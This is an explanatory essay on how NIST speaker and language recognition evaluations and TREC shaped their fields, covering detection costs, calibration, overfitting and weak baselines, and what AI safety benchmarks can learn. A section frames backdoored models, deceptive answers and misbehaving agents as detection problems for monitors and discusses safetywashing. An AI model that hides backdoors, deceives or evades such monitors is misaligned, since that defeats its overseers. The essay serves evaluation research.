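# How the design of shared evaluations shaped speaker recognition, language recognition and text retrieval, and what AI safety benchmarks can learn from it

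## What a shared task is, and how the NIST and TREC series run

A shared task is an evaluation in which many research teams build systems for the same problem, using the same data and rules. An independent organiser hands out the test material without the answers and scores every submission in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, has organised three of the longest-running series: the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), on search, since 1992, and evaluations of speaker recognition and language recognition since 1996. Designers of AI safety tests now face many of the choices that NIST has made and revised in these series.

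With an ordinary benchmark, a team can download the data, run its own system and announce the result. In a shared task, other people measure the system's performance. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) treats this separation of roles as basic to the method and holds that independent evaluators, not the researchers under evaluation, should report performance. NIST's *TREC Lingo*, a guide for newcomers, instead emphasizes data sets that stay useful to researchers long after the event.

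### Why funders turned to shared tasks

The linguist Mark Liberman traces the method to a gap in US government funding. By his account, the government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation between 1975 and 1986, largely because of John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had attacked both fields in the 1960s. Pierce complained that people built elaborate speech recognisers at great expense and learned nothing certain from them. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), restarted the funding with a design that met this complaint. NIST, as a neutral party, would compute a well-defined, objective score on shared data. A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the scheme as originally a safeguard against fraud.

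Many researchers disliked the evaluations at first and compared them to being back in first grade. But sponsors could now follow progress from year to year, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without any DARPA money. Liberman credits the evaluations with the three decades of progress that followed. But funding was also nearly continuous in those decades and computers became much faster, and a history of this kind is not enough to separate the effects of evaluations, funding and computing power.

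Text retrieval researchers did share data, but very little of it. The best-known collection, built at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, held 1,400 abstracts of aerospace articles, and Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* puts the largest collections of the next two decades at about 10,000 documents. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* noted that groups using the same collection made no concerted effort to evaluate in the same way and compare results, and that no collection was close to the size of a real archive. Some techniques that seemed sensible, such as indexing by phrases, had repeatedly failed to help on the small collections, and nobody could tell whether the techniques or the collections were at fault.

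In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a collection of around a million documents. NIST proposed an open series of workshops instead of a one-off product. It would gather the documents and pay for the labelling, which no single group could afford, and would use the participants' search results to choose which documents people needed to label.

### One evaluation from plan to release

The speaker recognition evaluation of 2024 followed the usual cycle. On 10 June NIST (2024) published a plan that set out the task, data, scoring formula and rules. The task was to decide whether a given person is present in a given recording. NIST revised the plan four times between mid-July and 7 October, once to add recordings with several people talking.

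Development data became available in July. It consisted of recordings of 20 people, with the answers, from the same collection as the test. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which gathers and distributes speech and text for research, had recruited people outside North America to make phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Teams could also obtain a common training set. Each team had to enter at least one system whose speech training used only this set (the "fixed" condition), so that NIST could compare methods rather than collections of recordings. In the optional "open" condition, teams could train on any data. *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Lee, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that six of the seven teams that entered both conditions did better with the extra data.

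The test opened on 24 September. Teams received the recordings and a list of trials, but no answers. In each trial, the system had to judge whether a given recording contained a given person. Teams ran their systems on their own computers and sent back a score for every trial. NIST forbade them to listen to the recordings or to use material from one trial in deciding another. Submissions closed on 25 October for the fixed condition and on 1 November for the open one. NIST withheld results from any team that had not sent an adequate written description of its system.

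Results went out on 8 November, and the teams met in Puerto Rico on 3 and 4 December for a compulsory workshop. At the workshop, teams explain their systems and, according to the event notice (NIST, 2024), give feedback for the next evaluation. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, count 11 teams from 26 sites and report that systems built on a single model were competitive with combinations of several. Often only preliminary results are ready by the workshop, and analysis continues well after it. *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*, a special session at the speaker recognition conference Odyssey 2026, invited further work on the same data.

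The public gets the test and its answers last. *2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation Test and Development Sets* (Greenberg, Walker and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, and the Linguistic Data Consortium (2026) published the 2021 speaker data in December 2025. Participants get old tests sooner. The 2021 speaker test was already part of the common training set for 2024. NIST needs new recordings for each round because a test can't serve as a blind test again once it has become training data.

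TREC runs every year. Researchers propose "tracks", each built around one search problem. Even existing tracks must apply again to continue, according to NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027*. Teams get documents and practice queries in the spring and the final queries two or three weeks before the deadline. TREC's assessors, many of them retired intelligence analysts, judge documents after the submissions arrive, and only those that the systems ranked near the top. In the speaker series, by contrast, NIST knows who is speaking on its recordings before any team submits. For 2026, NIST promised scores by about the end of September in its *Call for Participation* and set the conference for 16 to 20 November. Papers and data become public only after an embargo, which gives participants time to publish first.

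### The size of the three series

The first speaker evaluation, in 1996, had 10 systems and 4,000 trials. Greenberg (2024), in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, counts about 20 evaluations since then, with hundreds of systems and millions of trials in the recent ones. The trials number in the millions because recordings are paired with one another. Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, list about six million trials in the audio test, made from the voices of only 182 people. Such a test can measure small error rates, but its trials are far from independent because they reuse the same voices.

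NIST's language recognition evaluations began with an exploratory test in 1996. According to NIST's page for the evaluations, there was too little interest for a regular series, and the next round was not held until 2003. The 2022 round was the ninth (NIST, 2022). It covered 14 languages and varieties spoken in Africa, and 16 teams made 65 submissions on 26,473 speech segments.

TREC opened with 25 systems and about two gigabytes of text, mostly news, trade articles and government documents. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports that by 2025 TREC had ten tracks and 73 groups from 23 countries, and that several tracks now test systems that write an answer with citations instead of listing documents.

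### Trials, misses and false alarms

Suppose a bank checks callers by voice. It has a recording of a customer, Maria, and someone calls claiming to be her. Deciding whether the voice on the call is Maria's is one trial. It is a target trial if the caller is Maria and a non-target trial if the caller is anyone else. A miss is a "no" on a target trial, which turns Maria away. A false alarm is a "yes" on a non-target trial, which lets a stranger into her account. If Maria calls 200 times and the system rejects her 10 times, the miss rate is 10/200, or 5%. If strangers call 50 times and the system accepts one of those calls, the false alarm rate is 1/50, or 2%.

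Behind each yes or no there is a score. NIST asks for a log-likelihood ratio:

score = ln [ P(recording, if the speaker is Maria) / P(recording, if the speaker is someone else) ]

A score of 0 means the recording is equally probable whether or not Maria is speaking, and a score of 2.3 means it is about ten times as probable if she is. The system answers "yes" when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold admits fewer strangers but turns Maria away more often, so one system can produce many pairs of miss and false alarm rates, called operating points. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. NIST ranks systems by detection cost, a weighted sum of the two rates, at thresholds fixed before anyone sees the answers. Gonzalez-Rodriguez, in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, warns that a system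 which separates voices very well can still do badly on this measure if its threshold is wrong. Calibration is the extent to which scores can be taken at face value, so that a threshold chosen in advance works.

The same terms apply to language recognition. If the target language is Zulu, failing to detect it in a Zulu recording is a miss, and mistaking Xhosa for Zulu is a false alarm.

TREC scores ranked lists of documents. A team's system receives a "topic", a statement of what somebody wants to know, and returns documents in order of likely usefulness. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If 6 of the first 10 documents are relevant and the collection holds 30 relevant ones, precision at ten is 0.6 and recall at ten is 0.2. Recall is one minus the miss rate, but precision can't be calculated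 from the false alarm rate alone because it also depends on how rare relevant documents are.

### How a score can rise without progress

One way is adaptive overfitting, in which a team picks among systems by their scores on one test set and the gain vanishes on new data of the same kind. If 20 systems with the same true error rate of 10% are tested on the same 1,000 trials, chance alone spreads their measured rates with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the systems err independently, the best of the 20 will show an error rate of about 8.2% on average, and a team that reports it will appear to have cut errors by almost a fifth. The 2024 speaker evaluation left little room for this because NIST accepted one submission per system and returned scores only after the deadline.

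A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the test data but has nothing to do with the ability being tested. The gain from using it may well survive on new data with the same flaw. The 2021 speaker test shows how easily a shortcut can arise. Among the audio trials that counted towards the official score, 48,838 target trials paired two calls from the same phone number, and no non-target trials did. People mostly call from their own phones, so a system that picked up traces of the phone or line could have gained on those trials without recognising voices any better. The organisers also included 66,163 target trials without a matching number, where this shortcut would fail.

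Scores can also rise because the test has become easier. In the 2022 language evaluation, Lee and colleagues found that errors fell sharply as recordings grew longer, up to 15 or 20 seconds of speech, and that telephone speech was harder than broadcast speech. Unchanged systems would therefore score better if an organiser switched to longer recordings or used more broadcast speech. NIST had this problem in 2021, when its new videos were less varied than those of 2019. It cut the test recordings to random lengths between 10 and 60 seconds to make the task harder, but nobody can tell from the scores alone whether that restored the old difficulty. Any comparison of raw scores across years is uncertain for the same reason, including the claim in NIST's *About TREC* that retrieval effectiveness roughly doubled in the first six years, unless somebody runs the old and new systems on the same test.

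### AI safety problems of the same form

Several problems in AI safety are also detection problems, and the same vocabulary applies to them with little change. A backdoor (second row below) is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that only a secret trigger activates.

| Problem | One trial | Target trial | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A message to a model | The message seeks help with causing harm | The filter lets it through | The filter blocks an innocent question |
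| Hidden backdoors | A model | The model contains a backdoor | The inspector passes it | The inspector rejects a clean model |
| Deceptive answers | A model's answer | The answer contradicts what the model can be shown to know | The detector accepts it | The detector flags an honest answer |
| Agent misbehaviour | A log of an AI agent's actions | The agent broke its instructions or a safety rule | The monitor lets it carry on | The monitor stops legitimate work |

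Correct answers are harder to obtain for some rows than for others. An organiser who plants a backdoor knows it is there, much as NIST knows who made a call. But a false answer may be deceptive or merely mistaken, and the organiser cannot tell which from how the data was collected.

Safety tests also have to account for people who try to defeat the system. In an ordinary speaker recognition test, the impostors don't try to sound like the target. Bonastre and colleagues describe one system whose equal error rate rose from 2.5% to over 50% when the most effective synthetic and converted voices replaced those impostors. They caution that the higher figure overstates the danger wherever such attacks are rare. Even so, the 2.5% rate did not measure how the system would perform against someone trying to fool it.

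## Telling real progress from a rising score

The training data and the test usually both change between rounds of a shared task, so the best error rate can fall without any improvement in methods. It can also rise while methods are improving, because organisers tend to make tests harder as systems get better.

In text retrieval, the choice of test queries, which TREC calls topics, can change scores a lot. TREC's usual measure is average precision, which for one topic is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, with relevant documents that the system never returns counted as zero. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system puts them at ranks 1 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, show that the best system's score on the 50 topics of TREC-8 ranged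 from nearly perfect on some to barely 0.1 on others. A new set of 50 topics can therefore change a system's average score even if nobody has changed the system.

TREC also changed its topics on purpose. According to Voorhees and Harman's *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, topics in the first two years were very detailed and listed related concepts, while each topic in the fourth year was a single sentence. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues consider it effectively invalid to compare techniques tested in different years of a track.

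An organiser can include part of an old test in the new one, as NIST did in 2003 with conversations from its 2002 speaker evaluation. Old and new systems then face some identical trials. But teams may have studied the old material, so a gain on it may partly reflect familiarity.

Evaluators can also run one unchanged system on both tests. Suppose the best error rate is 4% one year and 5% the next, while the unchanged system goes from 8% to 12.5%. The best system made half as many errors as the unchanged one in the first year and 40% as many in the second, so the field probably improved even though the best error rate rose. This assumes that the new test is harder for every system to the same degree.

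A longitudinal rerun needs fewer assumptions. Researchers rebuild old methods and run them alongside new ones on tests from several years, using training data they control. This is a lot of work, and few groups have done it.

### Five generations of speaker recognition

The speech group at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic first entered NIST's speaker evaluations in 2006. Its members kept hearing that a simple method from the 1990s, given today's training data, would probably do as well as a neural network. Matějka, Plchot and colleagues tested this in *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT* (2020) by rebuilding five methods that had each been state of the art.

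The oldest method, the Gaussian mixture model, describes the distribution of sounds in a person's speech by adjusting a general model of many speakers. It does little to correct for a change of telephone, which alters the sound of a voice. Eigen-channel compensation adds a model of how recordings vary with the telephone and line, and discounts that variation. Joint factor analysis also learns the main ways speakers differ. The i-vector method condenses each recording into a short list of numbers, 600 in this study, and a second model then separates the speaker's contribution from the telephone's. The x-vector method produces a similar summary with a neural network trained to tell thousands of speakers apart.

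The group ran these methods on telephone speech from six NIST tests. It skipped 2005, which overlapped heavily with 2006, and 2012, when the rules were too different. It compared equal error rates because NIST had changed the weights in its official detection cost over the years. For each test, the group trained every method on the NIST data released in earlier years, plus Switchboard, a collection of English telephone calls.

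| Test | Speakers in the training data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2,594 | X-vectors did worse than i-vectors, joint factor analysis and eigen-channel compensation |
| 2006 | 2,904 | X-vectors came first; joint factor analysis only matched eigen-channel compensation |
| 2008 | 5,217 | X-vectors led clearly; i-vectors and joint factor analysis were about level |
| 2010 | 6,413 | X-vectors led clearly; i-vectors and joint factor analysis were level, well ahead of eigen-channel compensation |
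| 2016 | 6,919 | X-vectors and i-vectors were about level |
| 2018 | 7,140 | Each newer method improved on the one before |

Newer methods did better on most tests, but not all. The group suspects that the neural network had too little training data in 2004. All its training speech was also in English, while the test covered five languages. By 2006 there was enough data, and a single x-vector system trained only on what was available then beat the combination of 11 systems that the group and its partners had submitted that year. Speaker recognition could have improved this much 12 years earlier if somebody had known the method.

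Some of that gap has other causes. The rebuilt eigen-channel system also beat the group's 2006 entry, which used the same technology, because that entry had not used Switchboard. The reruns benefit from hindsight too, since the i-vector systems include a normalisation step published only in 2011, even on the older tests. The bias is reversed for 2016 and 2018, when the original entries did somewhat better than the reruns because only the original entries had been adapted to the new recording conditions.

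To measure the difficulty of the tests, the group trained all five methods on VoxCeleb, a set of celebrity interviews from YouTube with 7,146 speakers, and used no NIST data. Because each method and its training data stayed the same, any change in its error rate had to come from the test. For most systems, the error rate was higher on the later tests. One cause was shorter test recordings, which averaged about 140 seconds of speech in 2010 and about 35 in 2016 and 2018. The 2016 and 2018 tests also used languages other than English and calls made outside the United States.

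The x-vector system, however, performed about equally well on the tests up to 2010, while joint factor analysis and i-vectors did increasingly badly on the later ones. The measured change in difficulty therefore depends on the system used. An organiser who keeps a single reference system can easily over- or underestimate the change, so it would be safer to keep several of different kinds.

The group then kept to the 2010 test and varied the training data, which answered the sceptics. The Gaussian mixture model performed about the same with every amount of telephone speech. The three middle methods improved until they had roughly 5,200 speakers and hardly at all after that. X-vectors needed at least 2,900 speakers to work properly, then kept improving and ended up best. So more data would not have let the 1990s method catch up. But the x-vector's advantage comes largely from its ability to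 use more data, so nobody can divide the progress neatly between methods and data. The comparison is complicated by the fact that only the x-vector network also trained on copies of the recordings with added noise, music or echo, although earlier studies had found that such copies did little for i-vectors.

The group changed one thing at a time on two newer tests that used recordings from outside the telephone network. Error rates fell with newer methods, fell again with training data that resembled the test, and fell again with higher-quality audio. A yearly best score would have shown only the combined effect of these changes.

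The 2010 test was the last regular NIST round with only English speech, and it remained a popular benchmark for years. The best published equal error rates on its telephone speech eventually dropped below 1%. Matějka and colleagues attribute this partly to over-tuning of model settings and the choice of training data. Their own systems, without special tuning, reached about the same results as entries in the original evaluation. They don't estimate how much of the later improvement would vanish on new recordings. Still, unlike the 2010 entrants, the teams that set the later records had seen the answers.

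A ranking can also hide progress. Niko Brümmer entered a system with eigen-channel compensation in 2004, and it worked very well. Few people noticed, because it was not part of a top-performing entry. The method became the standard only after it did well again in 2006. Top entries often combine many systems (the group's joint entry in 2016 had 18), so the final score is little help in working out which component was responsible for the result.

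### Text retrieval: fast gains, then a flat decade

For TREC, the best early evidence comes from Cornell University's SMART search engine. Cornell's researchers ran the SMART versions from each of the first seven conferences, 1992 to 1998, on all seven test sets. Voorhees and Harman report that the last version scored markedly higher than the first on every set. The reruns support NIST's claim that effectiveness roughly doubled, so that a search that had returned three good documents among the first ten would now return six. SMART's official scores had begun to decline in the same period, mainly because the topics had become harder, so someone who saw only the yearly scores would have thought the system was getting worse.

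The results on the 1998 topics are the most convincing, because nobody could have tuned any of the seven versions on the answers to those topics. The oldest version may have been at some disadvantage, since it was built for a contest with much longer topics. SMART is only one system, although Voorhees and Harman consider it representative because other systems performed comparably.

Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, cite the SMART researchers' own finding that they had improved their system's results by an average of 20% to 25% a year up to 1997. At 20% a year, a score doubles in about four years. If it only doubled over all six years, the gains must have slowed, which fits Harman and Buckley's description of the curves for nearly all systems as flat by 1998.

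They offer two explanations. The first is that researchers had moved on to newer tasks, such as searching across languages. The second is that the early techniques had helped with most topics, while later ones helped with some and hurt others, so the average stayed the same. One early success was pseudo-relevance feedback, in which a system assumes that its first results are relevant, adds words from them to the query and searches again.

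*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results on TREC collections from papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments claimed gains, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search on these collections had improved. A short companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), counted 108 papers and found no upward trend on the standard search task. Hardly any results beat the best automatic system from the original TREC round, and even in 2008 many new results were below the median from a decade earlier. Terrier, a search engine that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, beating all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

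The best score among many TREC entries is partly luck, so falling short of it is only weak evidence against a single paper. But later researchers had years to study the answers, which the original teams had not seen. The survey also found that published scores kept rising on one web search task from 2003, which shows that its method could detect progress.

The survey covers papers, so TREC's own entries might still have improved in the meantime. To check, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search engines, in 17 configurations, as reference systems on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, and compared the original entries with them. Neither the median nor the top entries gained on the reference systems over those years. This is consistent with the SMART reruns if most of the improvement came in TREC's first few years, but an average annual gain can't show whether it did.

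### How weak baselines produce improvements on paper

A typical retrieval paper adds an idea to an existing system, the baseline, and shows that the score goes up. If the baseline is poor, the improvement can be statistically significant even though the new system scores below older ones. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin describes an unnamed 2018 paper whose neural method raised average precision on TREC's 2004 "Robust" collection from 0.238 to 0.272, an improvement of 14%. Lin then carefully tuned an older method, a standard ranking formula with pseudo-relevance feedback, and scored 0.299 with the same division of the data, which put the new method 9% below the older one. The paper's main experiments used another collection, though, and it did achieve its aim of improving existing neural models.

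Lin believes the largest cause is unequal effort. Researchers tune their own method much more carefully than the baseline, since a better baseline makes their contribution look smaller. This can happen without dishonesty. Results were also hard to compare because the 108 papers surveyed by Armstrong and colleagues used 83 different test collections. Many of these were made by selecting or recombining parts of the standard ones, so reviewers often had no earlier score to check against.

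Many separate gains can add up to little progress if they overlap. Suppose one team adds synonyms to queries from a dictionary and another adds related words taken from the first search results. Each raises the score from 0.25 to 0.28, but both mainly help the system find documents that use different words from the query. A system with both additions may still score only 0.28, so the two reported improvements of 12% would amount to 12% in total.

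TREC had supplied the documents, queries and answers, but it had no control over what researchers used for comparison in later papers. At that point the shared task had become an ordinary benchmark again. Armstrong and colleagues responded with a public database where authors and reviewers could look up the best known scores. They admitted that using it would be hard on authors, because few new methods could compete with established systems.

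The habit persisted. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) reviewed 109 papers with results on the Robust collection, most of them from 2005 to 2018, and again found no upward trend. The highest score, 0.369, was from 2009. A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the median TREC entry of 2004, and in almost a quarter even the best result was below that median. Sixty per cent of the papers scored below the older feedback method with its default settings.

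### Do the gains add up?

Kharazmi and colleagues argue that many people read too much into the flat curves. Armstrong's graphs compared all results with TREC's best score, which usually came from a system that had the full description of each topic. Many later papers had used only the topic's title, a few words long, which makes the task harder. Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with TREC's best title-only entry. On every collection they re-examined, papers had beaten that entry more than once, and on two collections most papers had. The claim that search had not improved at all was therefore too strong. The same objection may apply to Yang and colleagues' comparison with TREC's best entry, but it doesn't affect their median, which comes from title-only entries.

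Kharazmi and colleagues, however, drew a harsher conclusion about weak baselines than Armstrong's group. Armstrong's group had switched common techniques on and off in one search engine and found that their gains added up on average, though not in every case. Kharazmi and colleagues took 71 TREC entries of varying quality and applied newer techniques for diversifying results, which try to cover several meanings of a query. The most successful technique significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak entries but only 3 of the 10 strong ones. It also used a list of subtopics derived from TREC's own answers, which no real search engine would have. The six variants without that list improved none of the strong entries, and most made some of those entries significantly worse.

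The strong entries still had room to improve. When the researchers used the answers to put each entry's first 100 documents into the best possible order, scores were on average 24% higher than the diversification techniques had achieved. A second set of tests, on searching short social media posts with 30 entries, gave similar results. Testing on several weak baselines didn't solve the problem either, because at best it showed that a technique was unlikely to do harm. Kharazmi and colleagues conclude that a new technique has to be tested against the state of the art.

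Yang and colleagues did this for neural networks. They added five neural ranking models to the well-tuned feedback method, and only one improved the score significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315, or 4%. The paper that introduced this model had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, or 9%, over a weaker baseline. So the improvement was real, but in percentage terms it was less than half as large against the stronger baseline.

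Such scepticism about neural rankers soon stopped being justified. Yang and colleagues mention in passing a 2019 model by MacAvaney and colleagues, which they left out of their count because its paper did not report average precision. On another measure, which gives most credit for relevant documents near the top of the first 20, that model scored 0.538, compared with 0.451 for the tuned feedback method and 0.472 for the best of the five neural models. The set-ups may have differed in detail, but the gap is much larger than any gain the five models had brought. MacAvaney's model built on a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, whereas the five earlier rankers had little to learn from beyond TREC's relevance judgments and ready-made word vectors. Yang and colleagues had suggested that these judgments might not be enough to train models that match by meaning.

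The x-vector's poor result on the 2004 speaker test looks very similar. In both cases, neural networks offered little in a fair comparison, and that finding held only for the training data used. A fair comparison can show that a reported gain is not real, but it is much weaker evidence that a whole approach will fail.

### When safety scores follow general capability

The same problem is worse in tests of AI safety. A new language model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and general ability as well as in the safety work done on it, and greater general ability can raise a safety score without any safety work. For instance, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions partly measures how much the model knows.

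Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how common this is. They combined each model's results on general benchmarks into a single capability score, then measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks tracked it across dozens of models. Many safety scores tracked it closely and also rose with the computing power used in training. A developer can train a larger model and present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

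A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that gives fewer false answers because it knows more is safer to rely on. But we can't tell from the score whether a particular safety technique worked, or whether safety is keeping pace with ability. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

Rerunning older safety methods alongside newer ones would separate the effects better than a correlation can. Researchers could apply an older method to one copy of a base model and a newer method to another, then run both copies on the same tests. They would need to tune the older method as much as the newer one. They would then repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger base models, because a method that fails on a weak model may work on a strong one, as x-vectors failed with the data of 2004 and succeeded with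 that of 2006. The copies should also have the best existing protections before researchers add a new one. If safety techniques behave like the search techniques that Kharazmi and colleagues tested, one that helps a poorly protected model may do nothing for a well-protected model, or even weaken it.

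## Choosing the metric: misses, false alarms and their costs

The weights in NIST's detection cost can change which of two systems ranks higher, and can make a system with respectable error rates score worse than one that gives the same answer on every trial. When organisers set the weights, they decide how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss.

### From two error rates to one cost

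Suppose a system checks 10,000 calls, of which 100 come from the person it is looking for. It misses 20% of those, or 20 calls, and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 calls. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the errors cost 20 × 10 + 99 × 1 = 299. Rejecting every call would miss all 100 of the person's calls and cost 1,000. The system therefore costs 0.299 times as much as rejecting every call.

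NIST's detection cost does the same sum with rates instead of counts. The expected cost per trial is

cost = C_Miss × P × (miss rate) + C_FA × (1 − P) × (false alarm rate)

Here C_Miss is the cost of one miss, C_FA is the cost of one false alarm, and P is the assumed share of target trials. As Przybocki, Martin and Le explain in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, P describes a possible use of the technology and need not match the share of target trials in the test. An organiser can include many target trials to measure the miss rate well and still score the test as if targets were rare.

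The raw cost is hard to interpret, so NIST divides it by the cost of the better of two systems that ignore their input. One rejects everything and costs C_Miss × P, and the other accepts everything and costs C_FA × (1 − P). When targets are rare, rejecting everything is usually cheaper. Dividing by C_Miss × P gives

normalised cost = (miss rate) + beta × (false alarm rate)

beta = (C_FA / C_Miss) × (1 − P) / P

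Rejecting everything now scores 1, and a perfect system scores 0. Beta is the only weight left. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011) show in *The BOSARIS Toolkit* that the three original parameters always reduce to one number in this way, so two organisers who choose different costs and frequencies may still be using the same metric. The table applies four of NIST's settings to the system with 20% misses and 1% false alarms.

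| Setting | C_Miss | C_FA | P | Beta | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting up to 2008 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.299 |
| Main test, 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 10.19 |
| First setting, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 1.19 |
| Second setting, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 199 | 2.19 |

Under the first 2024 setting, a miss costs the same as a false alarm. The 20 misses and 99 false alarms cost 119, while rejecting all the calls would cost 100. A user with those costs would do better to switch the system off, or at least raise its threshold. The system might separate voices well enough to score far below 1 at a stricter threshold.

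### DET curves and the equal error rate

NIST shows a system's performance at every threshold with a detection error tradeoff (DET) curve, which has the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis. *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, by Martin, Doddington and colleagues, proposed it as a replacement for the older receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The ROC curve plots correct detections against false alarms on linear scales, which crowds the curves of all good systems into one corner.

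The DET curve stretches both axes so that equal distances represent equal numbers of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An error rate of 16% lies one standard deviation from the 50% mark, 2.3% lies two and 0.13% lies three. The step from 2.3% to 0.13% therefore takes up as much room as the step from 16% to 2.3%, which makes small error rates readable. If a system's scores are normally distributed for both kinds of trial, its curve is a straight line. Most of the curves Martin and colleagues had seen were close to straight.

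The equal error rate is the point where this curve crosses the diagonal. It is easy to understand and needs no assumptions about costs. Przybocki and colleagues give two reasons why NIST did not make it the main measure. First, NIST was interested in uses where false alarms must be much rarer than misses, and the equal error rate lies on a different part of the curve. Second, the equal error rate assumes that somebody has already found the right threshold.

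Brümmer and de Villiers defend the equal error rate as a target for developers. If misses and false alarms cost the same and the threshold is always the best one, a system's overall share of wrong answers can't exceed its equal error rate, however common or rare targets are. Reducing the equal error rate therefore tends to lower the whole curve. But they add that costs can still rise at operating points far from the diagonal, which are the ones that matter when targets are rare.

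### Calibration and thresholds fixed in advance

The cost formula also determines the best threshold. A system should output "yes" when the expected cost of a wrong "yes" is no greater than that of a wrong "no". By Bayes' rule, this is when the likelihood ratio is at least beta. NIST's scores are natural logarithms of likelihood ratios, so with a beta of 99 the threshold is ln(99), or about 4.60. For the second 2024 setting it is ln(199), or about 5.29.

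NIST applies these thresholds itself and calls the result the actual cost. It also calculates the minimum cost, the lowest achievable by choosing the threshold after seeing the answers. The difference between the two is the cost added by poor calibration.

Poor calibration can double a system's actual cost. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive formulas for a well-calibrated system whose scores are normally distributed. By these formulas, such a system with an equal error rate of 2% would miss 17.5% of targets and accept about 0.08% of non-targets at a threshold of 4.60, for a cost of 0.25. If the same system overstated every likelihood ratio tenfold, the order of its scores would not change, so neither would its DET curve, equal error rate and minimum cost. At the fixed threshold, however, misses would fall to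 6.7% and false alarms would rise to 0.45%, raising the actual cost to 0.51.

An evaluator can check a system's likelihood ratios against the answers. If the system is well calibrated, a ratio of 99 occurs 99 times as often among target trials as among non-target trials, relative to the size of each group. Brümmer and de Villiers describe a cruder check. If the actual cost at some operating point is above 1, the system is badly calibrated there, because ignoring its output would lead to better decisions.

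Until 2010 NIST required a yes or no for each trial as well as a score. NIST (2010) justified this by saying that setting a threshold is a necessary part of any detector and a hard research problem in its own right. But a team that knows the single operating point in advance can meet the requirement by adding a constant to all its scores, which may still be far too extreme or too moderate away from that point. From 2012, as van Leeuwen and Brümmer report, NIST dropped the yes or no, required likelihood ratios and scored them at two operating points. To do well at both, a system needs the right spacing between scores as well as the right overall level. However, the two thresholds for 2024 are only 0.69 apart, so they test the spacing over a narrow range.

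Brümmer and du Preez had already proposed a measure that covers all thresholds at once, called Cllr, and NIST adopted it as an optional extra in 2006. For a likelihood ratio LR, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over target trials + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-target trials]

A system that always answers 1, meaning "no evidence either way", scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If a system assigns a ratio of 1,000 to a stranger's voice, that trial contributes log₂(1,001), or about 10, to the second average, whereas a ratio of 1/1,000 would contribute almost nothing. Brümmer and du Preez interpret the measure as the amount of information that a detector delivers to its user, and they split it into a part due to poor separation of the two kinds of trial and a part due to poor calibration.

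Cllr suits an organiser who doesn't know how people will use the systems. It works poorly when targets are known to be rare, because it gives little weight to the operating points that matter in that case. For a system that ignores its input, less than 1% of the total Cllr comes from operating points with a beta of 99 or more. Doddington (2012), in *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition*, examined several good systems from 2010 and proposed a modified cost that better reflects calibration at the low false alarm rates that interest intelligence agencies.

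### What happened when NIST changed the weights

In 2010 NIST raised beta from 9.9 to 999 for its main test. It kept the old setting for most of the optional tests and reported minimum costs under both settings for the main one, so that people could compare the results with those from earlier years.

Brümmer and de Villiers, who took part, recall that teams at first did not know how to calibrate their systems for the new setting. NIST had also underestimated how many trials it would need. Martin and Greenberg (2010) report in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* that the lowest cost now typically came at false alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, and that NIST added a much larger set of trials at the teams' request. After this evaluation, Brümmer and de Villiers built calibration software that plots the actual and minimum costs over a wide range of betas and marks where there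 are too few errors for the results to be reliable.

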